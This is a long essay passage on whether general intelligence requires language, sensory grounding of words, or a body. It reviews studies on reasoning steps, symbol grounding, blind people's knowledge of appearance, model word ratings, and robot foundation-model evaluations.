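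There are about 400,000 subtractions of one three-digit number from a larger one, and most are rare in print. A network trained to predict text can therefore reduce its error more by learning to subtract than by memorising the answers it has seen. Similarly, if somebody in a story moves Ana's keys while she is out, the network needs some way of keeping track of what she knows to predict where she will look. Training doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the general method, since a shortcut may work well enough on the training text.

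In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues showed that a network can learn about the process behind a sequence by learning to predict it. They trained a small network to predict moves in written records of Othello games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The network's internal activity represented which player's disc was on each square. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. The experiment leaves open whether words can have meaning for such a system without perception.

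### Why writing down steps helps

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. A model with 100 layers can do roughly 100 successive operations per piece. If it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next piece, so the model can build on it. Writing 1,000 pieces allows up to about 100,000 successive operations.

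Suppose a coin is under one of five cups, and somebody swaps pairs of cups 300 times. If each layer can follow one swap, a model with 100 layers loses track of the coin unless it writes down the position along the way. Sometimes a shortcut avoids this problem. Here, one layer could combine the swaps in pairs, the next could combine those pairs, and so on, so that nine layers would be enough for all 300. But the model has to learn the shortcut, and many calculations have no known shortcut.

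How much written reasoning helps depends on the task. In Kelly and colleagues' test, longer reasoning helped a model far more with maths and symbols than with pictures. Writing about a picture can't restore a detail that the model failed to see. Some problems need little written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games almost as well with its reasoning effort set to "none", as long as its harness kept a record of the game.

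Intermediate steps don't have to be words. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer questions in different ways. One version answered immediately and another wrote out its reasoning. A third fed its internal activity, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input without turning it into a word. These are the percentages each version got right:

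| Type of reasoning | School maths problems | Logic problems that require planning |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediate steps | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Internal steps | 34.1% | 97.0% |

Written steps worked best for the maths problems, but internal steps worked much better for the logic problems. Hao and colleagues think that an internal state can keep several possible routes open, while a written step usually commits the model to one. However, the model learned to reason internally from written examples, which the researchers gradually removed during training. Without those examples, the internal version scored only 14.4% on the maths problems. These results may not hold for much larger models.

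### Landgrebe and Smith's argument about conversation

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no machine can fully master human conversation, and that a machine without this ability can't have general intelligence. They made this argument in 2019 and at greater length in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*.

Their argument is mathematical. A computer can hold a conversation only by running a mathematical model of conversation, which people either write or have the computer learn from examples. Nobody knows how to write one, and learning one requires examples that fairly represent the situations the machine will encounter later. But what someone says next can depend on everything said so far and on both speakers' lives and intentions, and any remark can change the subject or purpose of the conversation. Landgrebe and Smith therefore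 conclude that past conversations are not a fair sample of future ones. They accept that machines could manage conversations in highly restricted settings.

Current language models have gone well beyond restricted settings and can discuss almost any subject. They can follow changes of topic because their input normally includes the whole conversation so far. They don't know a stranger's life history, but people also talk to strangers without knowing it. A model only needs to give one of many sensible replies. It doesn't have to predict exactly what a particular person would say, which may well be impossible.

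In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. Five minutes is too short to show that a machine has mastered conversation, and a machine can seem human without being very intelligent. But the conversations could go in any direction, and that openness was supposed to make them impossible to model.

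Landgrebe and Smith could reply that machines will still fail at something harder, such as keeping up a friendship or a negotiation for years. That may be true, but it would have to be tested. Their general argument doesn't show where the limit is, because a sample can be more or less representative. People also learn to talk from a limited number of past conversations and then cope with new ones.

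### Which claim about language survives

The evidence counts against the constitutive claim. People with severe aphasia can calculate and reason, and Hao and colleagues' model could solve problems without putting its intermediate steps into words. Defining general intelligence to include conversation would make language a required skill, but it wouldn't show that other kinds of thinking depend on language.

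The acquisition claim is plausible for specific abilities, such as counting large sets and perhaps understanding false beliefs. It is much weaker for thinking in general, given what people can learn without a full language. Language models can't settle the matter, because they learned mostly from text. A machine that became general without any training on language would refute the claim, but nobody has built one.

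The efficiency claim has the best support. Counting words make exact matching much easier, and written steps let a model do longer calculations with the same network. Language also gives a learner access to what other people have already worked out, which may save more effort than any change it makes to the learner's own reasoning.

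## Whether words need grounding in the senses

A language model can discuss lemons at length without having tasted, held or seen one. Its training links the word "lemon" to other words, such as "sour" and "squeeze". Many researchers doubt that this is enough for understanding, because the word lacks grounding, meaning a connection to actual lemons through perception, action or some other causal link.

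A model's concepts could differ from a person's without limiting what the model can do. Someone born without a sense of smell probably has an unusual concept of a rose, but could still run a flower shop. We therefore need separate evidence about how closely a model's concepts resemble a person's and about what the model can do.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. You look up one string of characters and find another, then look that up and find more, without ever reaching anything you understand. An English speaker might eventually manage it, as codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts, because she already has a language tied to the world and can guess what people tend to write about. Someone with no first language could not learn what the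 words mean this way. Harnad thought that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as the person with no first language, and he called this the symbol grounding problem.

He didn't think every word needs its own link to the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight after hearing that it looks like a horse with stripes. A modest number of grounded words could be enough to ground all the others in this way, but a system with no grounded words can't ground any.

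Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the argument a new form in 2020. They imagined two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, and when she describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, a compliment is a good enough reply. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

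Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They expected this to show in unfamiliar situations. GPT-2 gave useless replies when they tried it on the bear message, but any current chatbot offers sensible advice. This shows that text alone can support much more ability than the story suggests, although the chatbot has an advantage over the octopus because its training text includes survival manuals as well as small talk. The sensible advice doesn't settle whether the words mean anything to the chatbot. Harnad still holds, in *Language writ large*, that language models completely lack grounding in the senses, and suggests that constraints within language itself explain some of their apparent depth.

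### What text carries from the world

People write about a world they have perceived, so patterns in their text reflect patterns in that world. Lemons and limes appear in similar sentences because people do similar things with them. A learner could pick up many of these patterns from text without seeing either fruit.

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, measured how much sensory information such patterns contain. They used the Lancaster norms, for which 3,500 people rated nearly 40,000 English words. The raters judged how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. The researchers represented 34,110 of the words as lists of numbers that a program had learned from text, and trained a small network to predict the ratings from those lists. On words outside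 its training set, the network's average squared error was 0.016, about 43% lower than the 0.028 from guessing the average rating every time.

One objection is that text gives only the relations between words. A map that shows the distances between ten towns but no names doesn't reveal which dot is which. But naming a few towns may be enough to identify the rest. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a handful of examples that tied words to a simple world, such as what "left" means on a grid drawn in text. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, could then apply some related words that the examples didn't cover, such as "right". If this holds more widely, a learner that has read a great deal needs only a little grounding to connect its words to things.

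### Grounding borrowed from people

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. People perceive the world and write about it, and models exploit what people wrote. Their framework compares what a reader could conclude from a model's answer with what an ideally careful person could conclude from reliable sources. For a person in situation *h*, the answer is sound if

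P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that every conclusion in the model's set is also in the human set. Suppose someone wants to know the temperature at which water boils on top of Everest. Reliable sources support the conclusion "about 70 °C", so a model that answers 70 °C is sound, and one that answers 120 °C is hallucinating. A sound answer can still be false if the sources are wrong, and a hallucination can be true by luck. Floridi and colleagues consider hallucination intrinsic to this kind of system, because it has no direct access to the world.

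But people also borrow grounding from one another. In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the trees apart. Most people know about neutrons and Julius Caesar only from what others have said or written. If borrowed grounding is enough in these cases, a model's words can refer to things too. The model's disadvantage is that all its grounding is borrowed, which should matter most for questions whose answers nobody has written down, such as whether a particular step is slippery this morning.

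### Grounding without a body

A learner might get its own grounding without a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, from January 2026, defines intelligence as having motivation, predicting signals, understanding causes and learning from experience. The paper argues that prediction needs no grounding, since language models already predict text extremely well. It argues that the other three require an environment that responds consistently to the agent, so that the agent can tell better states from worse ones and learn what its actions cause.

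That environment could be digital. For example, an agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it has learned something about "delete" that it couldn't learn from a dictionary. Language models already get some such feedback when reinforcement learning rewards them for programs that pass their tests, because the result comes from running the program. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time. It can write its own tools and keep notes, and a cooperative human carries out its instructions.

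This argument works well for words about files, prices and programs, but less well for words like "slippery" or "heavy". The paper accepts that physical intuition may require a body, but argues that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That follows from its own four-part definition, but wouldn't follow from a definition of generality that includes fixing a car. The paper also concedes that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a digital world as rich as the physical one is hard to build.

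### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke underestimated what people can learn from language. He thought a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be a texture. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that a blind four-year-old called Kelli already understood that colour belongs to physical objects and that only the eyes can perceive it. Blind adults also know that orange is more like red than like blue.

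Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, investigated how people come to know what animals look like. They asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They then measured how closely the two groups' sortings matched and how easily sighted people could describe their own piles, with higher scores when people needed fewer words and agreed on them.

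| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (rank correlation) | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which is the easiest aspect of appearance to describe. This suggests that they don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues think that they infer it from what kind of animal something is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it probably has wings and feathers, but can't infer much about its colour.

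Blind participants' errors support this. Shown the names parrot, giraffe and ostrich, most sighted people picked the parrot as the odd one out in shape, while most blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. In the blind group, 55% correctly answered that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted people answered skin. Kim and colleagues could not exclude other explanations, including that people seldom mention animals' colours.

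Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, extended the idea to manufactured objects. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Both groups gave more colours to a fairy-tale book than to an instruction manual, and blind participants explained that colours catch a child's attention. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's.

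GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 with each group's estimates. Its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", a reminder not to read a model's explanations as reports of how it reached an answer. GPT-4 could have reasoned about what a manual is for or combined descriptions of many manuals, and we can't tell which from the estimates.

Models can do better than blind people on simple facts about colour. Hauptman and colleagues cite a study in which only half of the blind participants labelled bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted ones did. GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. Text contains these facts, but a person hears or reads too little language to learn them all. This fits the efficiency claim, since GPT-4 made up for its lack of sight by training on far more text than a person encounters. Smaller models sometimes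 get such facts wrong too, for example by calling bananas green, because people mention unusual colours more often than expected ones.

People born blind can still touch, hear, smell and move, so they show what happens when one sense is missing, which makes them an imperfect comparison for a language model. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that they produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as many for objects they could handle. People born blind also show that an unusual concept need not be much of a handicap, since someone with a mistaken belief about hippo fur can still practise law or learn chemistry.

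### Comparing models' ratings with people's

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested where models' concepts differ from people's by having four models from 2023 rate thousands of words, from "flower" to "justice". They used the eleven sensory and movement scales of the Lancaster norms and seven scales not directly about the senses, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is. The models at first replied that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked instead how strongly people experience each word. The test therefore measures what a model has learned about human experience.

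Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model's ratings matched one person's ratings as closely as another person's did. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no sign that the model did worse.

| Type of scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

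Xu and colleagues conclude that models recover the non-sensory features of concepts but fall short on the sensory and motor ones, which fairly describes three of the models. GPT-4 did much better. For sight, touch and hand movements, its ratings matched a person's more closely than another person's usually did. This standard is lenient, because individual people rate inconsistently. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average of many people's ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movement. But the correlation for excitement, which isn't a sensory scale, was only 0.64.

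Movement seems to be a larger problem for the GPT models than the senses. Xu and colleagues compared the overall arrangement of words, such as whether "pasta" lies closer to "noodles" than to "roses". The GPT models' match with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory ratings than for non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for movement ratings. One possible reason is that people rarely write about how they move, since readers already know which parts of the body climb a staircase. Another is that concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

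### When the form of the question changes the answer

A low rating score doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. Wu, Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words (*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, March 2026). On the evaluation words, the match between the model's arrangement of words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, so the model hadn't simply memorised numbers for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match for movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

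The improvement depended heavily on the format of the training data. A version fine-tuned on questions and answers about the senses hardly improved at giving ratings, and on five of the eleven scales it did no better than the original. Part of what the successful versions learned may therefore have been how people use a rating scale. They still had no senses, and came closer to people's ratings by training on examples of them, so their grounding was borrowed from people.

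Models also do worse when they have to choose what to mention. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (May 2026) asked 21 models to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: sensations and movements, feelings and other inner states, social life, and verbal associations.

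For each type, the researchers calculated whether models used it for the same words as people did. The average correlation with people was 0.38 for the best model and only 0.30 for GPT-5.4. Two separate groups of people would have correlated at about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. The human answers came from a German study, so translation may have contributed to the gap, but a second experiment with different words and categories produced nearly the same result, 0.37 against 0.92.

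When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as emotion, colour and morality, the best one reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people. The models could therefore recognise that a word relates to emotion, but they seldom mentioned emotion unprompted. Instruction training may contribute to this, since models without it were moderately closer to people in the listing task.

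Larger and generally stronger models matched human ratings better, but the properties they listed were not reliably closer to those people listed. Models have evidently improved at other work without learning to list properties as people do. This difference might still matter for writing a novel or comforting someone who is grieving, but the experiment didn't test such tasks.

### Whether images close the gap

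Many models now learn from pictures as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5 mostly on scales related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement, and for 26% when they compared Google's two models. They take this as a sign that pictures help. But GPT-4 was also stronger in other ways, and researchers disagree about whether it had learned from pictures. Xu and colleagues describe it as trained on text and images, while Hauptman and colleagues describe a version from the same month, June 2023, as trained only on text.

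Chlapanis and colleagues made a closer comparison between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and the corresponding versions that accept images. The image versions were no better at listing properties and were worse at rating words, scoring 0.46 against 0.51 for the smaller size and 0.52 against 0.70 for the larger. The versions may differ in other parts of their training, so this doesn't show that training on images made the ratings worse. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, but before fine-tuning, its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Accepting images evidently doesn't guarantee human-like concepts. It doesn't guarantee reliable vision either, since most of the models' errors in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions were visual.

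Pictures also carry information from only one sense. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) proposes testing models of hearing, and perhaps smell, in the same way to see which senses add anything to what language and vision already provide.

An earlier experiment isolated the contribution of vision more cleanly. In February 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published a network trained on recordings from a head camera that one child wore for a few hours a week between the ages of six months and two years. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking life, and paired still frames with what people were saying at the time. Training made the network's internal representations of a frame and an utterance more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't.

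Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's video, the network picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the pairs before training, so that the words no longer matched the scenes, performance fell to roughly chance. On photographs of objects the child had never seen, the network was right about 35% of the time.

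So a small amount of ordinary visual experience is enough to tie some nouns to things, without any built-in knowledge of what words mean. This supports part of Harnad's proposal, that a learner can ground a basic vocabulary through its senses. It doesn't show that grounding makes a learner more capable in general, because only a system that can see could take the test. A better test would give two networks the same speech, show only one of them the video, and compare them on questions that need no pictures. Even the network that saw the video couldn't pick up the ball, as the child could.

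## Whether intelligence needs a body that acts

The child who wore that camera could also chase the ball, squeeze it and drop it down the stairs. Several philosophers and roboticists think general intelligence depends on this kind of activity, not just on seeing what happens. Some of their arguments are about action in general, and software can act without a physical body.

### Skills that nobody can put into words

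Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who named the first-step fallacy, believed that a computer with no body, no childhood and no culture could not become intelligent at all. His main reason was that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't state it. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, revives the argument with an example from the scientist Michael Polanyi. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, which brings the bicycle back up. For a given angle of tilt, the right curve depends on the speed:

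curvature = constant ÷ speed²

A cyclist riding twice as fast needs to steer a curve only a quarter as sharp to correct the same tilt. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't stop a beginner from falling off.

This was a serious objection to expert systems, because their builders had to write the rules down. It is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples without being given rules. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, handles a kind of tacit knowledge, but argues that Go is an idealised world far simpler than the human one. He thinks computers can't acquire human-like intelligence while they "do not grow up, belong to a culture, and act in the world". This is an acquisition claim, since it is about how a mind gets its abilities.

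Dreyfus also drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought people have the concept of a hammer only because they grow up handling such things. The claim is constitutive if it means that being able to use a hammer is part of having the concept. But someone paralysed from birth could know what hammers are for and when a screwdriver would be better, and it would be odd to say they lacked the concept.

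Fjelland's evidence is out of date. He asked Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won a yearly contest for human-like conversation, whose hand he would be holding if the two of them shook hands. Mitsuku called the question dumb but couldn't explain why, and he concluded that computers fail because they are not in the world. Current language models can easily explain why, although they are not in the world either.

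### Robots without a map

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that engineers should stop giving robots internal models, because the world is its own best model. He built robots from layers of simple reactions. The lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a higher one could send it towards something distant. Each layer linked sensors to motors fairly directly. No central program held a map, so the robot had none to correct when somebody moved a chair.

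Building robots that react to their surroundings worked well for insect-like walking. The stronger claim, that intelligence consists of a body reacting to its surroundings, is harder to defend when a robot has to act on something it can't currently sense. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that had to fetch someone's medicine in a kitchen it had never been in before. The medicine was out of view, so the system located it from pictures it had stored earlier. Without a record of the room, the robot would have had to search.

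### Abstract ideas built from bodily ones

People say that they "grasp" an idea and that prices "rise". The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that such metaphors show how abstract thought develops from the experience of moving a body. Kremelberg uses their work in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence* to argue that AGI needs a body as similar to a human one as possible.

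Kremelberg's short paper makes all three kinds of claim. It cites the view that perception, thought and action partly constitute one another, then concludes that advanced abilities can develop only with a body. Near the end, it allows that embodiment may be just an efficient way to give a machine meaningful symbols. Much of its evidence is that brain areas for movement are also active when people understand language. That doesn't show that understanding language depends on those areas. Language areas also respond to pictures, but this doesn't show that people need language to understand pictures.

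In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested a related theory, that people understand another person's action by mentally simulating the same movement. They studied people born with absent or severely shortened arms, who had never been able to make the movements being tested. Across eight experiments, these people perceived, predicted and remembered hand and arm actions about as well as other people, with some variation between individuals. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the theory. It doesn't show that a mind could develop with no body at all, because the participants had moved and handled things in other ways all their lives.

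In the best-known experiment on the other side, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten walked around, and its movement, transmitted through bars, moved a second kitten in a basket, so the two saw nearly the same things. The kittens that had walked put out their paws when lowered towards a table and avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that had been carried did neither reliably. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, take this as evidence that interaction with the world is vital to cognitive abilities.

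The experiment supports only a narrow claim about acquisition. The kittens had to learn how their own movements changed what they saw, and the passenger kittens had no chance to do so. Held and Hein tested visually guided movement, not problem-solving or memory. The passengers also caught up after about two days of moving freely in a lit room.

### Learning causes by intervening

Suppose a lamp and a buzzer on a panel always go on and off together, too quickly for anyone to see which changes first. The lamp might control the buzzer, or the buzzer might control the lamp. An observer could watch for a year and get the same record in either case, because the two would be correlated in the same way whichever one was in control.

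Now wait until both are off and switch the lamp on by hand. If the buzzer sounds, the lamp controls it. If the buzzer stays silent, it doesn't. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for an action of this kind. If each device is on half the time, the two cases are:

| | Lamp controls buzzer | Buzzer controls lamp |
|---|---|---|
| P(buzzer on, given that the lamp is seen on) | 1 | 1 |
| P(buzzer on, given do(lamp on)) | 1 | 0.5 |

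The first row is the same in both cases but the second differs, so a single action can distinguish them, which watching alone can't do. If the buzzer stays silent, a hidden timer could also be controlling both devices. Switching the buzzer on by hand would test that.

Fjelland concludes that computers can't handle causes because they can't intervene in the world. His example is the physician John Snow, who had a suspect water pump closed during a cholera epidemic in London, after which the epidemic ended. But the epidemic was already fading by then, as Snow recognised. His better evidence came from comparing water companies. Homes supplied from a polluted part of the Thames had 315 deaths per 10,000 households, against 37 for homes supplied by a rival company. Snow hadn't decided who got which water, and neighbours often had different suppliers for reasons unrelated to their health, so he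 could learn the cause from a natural experiment without intervening.

A learner can also read that someone pressed the switch and the buzzer sounded. As with bodies, the claim that learning cause and effect requires acting then means only that somebody, not necessarily the learner, has to act, which is no obstacle to a language model.

Software can also intervene, as GPT-6 Astra did when it pressed keys to find out how the ARC-AGI-3 games worked. So the argument from causes is a good argument for action, but not for a body. It is strongest as a claim about efficiency, because a well-chosen action can replace a lot of observation.

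### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Tan and Jaiswal point out that GPT-4 could pass the American bar exam, which many people can't, while billions of people find food and shelter every day without thinking it remarkable. AI systems have now settled famous open problems in mathematics, which makes the contrast sharper.

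Moravec argued that because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has had time to refine these abilities, and people use them without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard. This explains why walking seems easy to people, but not why it is hard for a machine. Recognising faces is also an ancient ability, yet computers became good at it once they had millions of photographs to learn from.

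A second explanation is that people have recorded their words but not their movements. Nobody writes down how hard each finger presses on an egg. Companies are now trying to collect the missing data. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, collects recordings of human behaviour in a dataset called Index. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese news report by 腾讯科技, the dataset grows by about 35 minutes of activity every second, or nearly six years a day.

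Physical trials are also slow and expensive. A chess program can play thousands of games in the time a robot takes to pick up one cup, and someone then has to put the cup back before the next trial. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) employed up to 30 full-time operators to run a large robot test. They had to stop testing one model after a single attempt at a drawer because it wasn't safe to continue.

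Simulation avoids much of the time needed to practice on a physical robot. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for the robot's whole body, trained entirely in simulation across more than 200,000 parallel environments. Even if each ran no faster than real time, an hour would provide about 23 years of practice.

### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Many general-purpose robots now run a vision-language-action model. The software cuts each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also converts the words of an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and often the current angles of the robot's joints. A neural network combines these numbers and produces a movement. For a two-armed robot in Nguyen and colleagues' test, the movement is 14 numbers: a target angle for each of the six joints in each arm and a setting for each gripper. The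 motors move, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

The network has usually trained first on images and text, so it has already learned something about what towels look like. It then learns to move by imitation. Operators steer a robot through a task many times, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to bring its movements closer to the demonstrated ones. If the operators always closed the gripper when the corner of a towel was between its fingers, the network learns to close it when the cameras show something similar.

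Some models split the work between a slow network and a fast one. In Figure's *Helix*, the slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, while the fast one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

When a robot learns by imitating human operators, a small error can take it to a position they never reached. It then has no example to follow, so its next error is likely to be larger. Long tasks also give it many chances to fail. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will finish only about 60% of its attempts (0.95 to the power of 10).

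### Unfamiliar homes, objects and bodies

The robotics company Physical Intelligence argued in *π0.5* (2025) that doing even a simple task in a new place or with new objects has replaced agility as the biggest challenge. Figure tested this ability in September 2026 with a model called Helix 2.5, in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. They succeeded in 56% of trials, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). A Chinese report, 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), gives the count as 237 out of 420 and describes the evaluation as blind.

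According to 腾讯科技, tidying the living room counted as a success only if all 13 to 15 toys were put away, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. But Figure had already trained the model on these three chores in other places, so the test covered new homes and objects but not new tasks.

A second model with the same design and chore training, but without the recordings of human behaviour, succeeded only 9% of the time. This supports the view that a lack of data explains a large part of Moravec's paradox. The second model had no pretraining of any kind, so the result doesn't rule out that other kinds of data would also help.

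The result also complicates the lesson of the kittens, because a robot can evidently learn a good deal from the movements of other bodies. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, robots learned to navigate cluttered places using only video that people had filmed from their own point of view. Video is less useful for learning balance because it doesn't show how much force a leg needs, and Figure's whole-body controller learned from simulated movement instead.

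Nguyen and colleagues ran a broader and more independent test between 17 September and 28 October 2026, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task using whatever was there, and two models attempted it in turn on the same robot. The evaluator did not know which model was which, and none of the models had special training for the task.

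No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories, such as stacking things or handling cloth. The success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest. Figure's much higher score is not directly comparable, because Figure had trained its robots on the three chores they were tested on.

Three of the eight models were general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7), and the other five were trained specifically to control robots. In 901 comparisons between the two kinds, the general model got further with the task 394 times, the robot model got further 265 times, and they tied 242 times. On average, Claude and Astra did better than the robot models, and Grok did worse. Models that learned mainly from text, images and software can therefore direct a robot about as well as models built to do so. This is only weak evidence against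 the acquisition claim, because neither kind could do the tasks reliably and the general models may have been trained on some robot data.

The five robot models improved greatly with practice. Nguyen and colleagues gave each one 100 demonstrations of each task, then tested it 25 times per task on five tasks for each robot. These are the average success rates:

| Model | SO-101 (low-cost arm) | Franka (research arm) | YAM (two arms) | G1 (humanoid) |
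|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

People had produced all the demonstrations by steering the same robots, using a virtual reality headset for the humanoid. The humanoid's body could hang up keys and fold a towel when a person controlled it, so its zeros reflect the lack of a model that could control it.

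Skill after practice was also a poor guide to skill at unfamiliar tasks. Of the five robot models tested on the Franka arm, π0.5 came last without special training and first with it. This is Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to cope with something new, although the two tests also used different tasks and different starting versions of the models.

In *An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics*, robot models also performed much worse on kinds of object missing from their training data. GR00T N1.6, which did particularly well on this test, followed the instruction 55.6% of the time but completed the task only 26.1% of the time. Most models could pick out a tomato from a similar-looking object when the tomato was on the left, its usual place in training. When the tomato was on the right, every model except π0.5 still went for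 the object on the left.

*From Intention to Execution* likewise found, in 50 simulated tasks, that models in unfamiliar situations were often right about what to do but poor at doing it precisely. But scores in simulation are rising. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports 57.6% on the RoboCasa365 benchmark, where the previous best was 46.6%.

Most evidence of transfer between bodies comes from companies. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that carried its skills over to a different robot, which folded laundry without having seen the task before. Dream Labs says in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) that its model can control robots it has never seen, with no demonstrations from them, as long as they have two arms and simple parallel grippers. The new bodies are therefore not very different from the old ones. People adapt to a bigger change within minutes or hours when they pick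 up a litter-grabber or put on skis.

### Whether a simulated body or a computer counts

Researchers disagree about how much of a body a system needs to count as embodied. Tan and Jaiswal's definition includes bodies in virtual environments. Paolo and colleagues go much further and count anything that perceives, acts on and learns from its surroundings, including an intelligent router that directs network traffic. They consider the systems that choose posts on social media closer to embodiment than language models are, because those systems learn by trying things out on users.

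If embodiment is defined this broadly, the claim that AGI needs it excludes very few systems. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again already perceives and acts. If its weights stay fixed, it fails only the requirement to keep learning, which doesn't depend on having a physical body.

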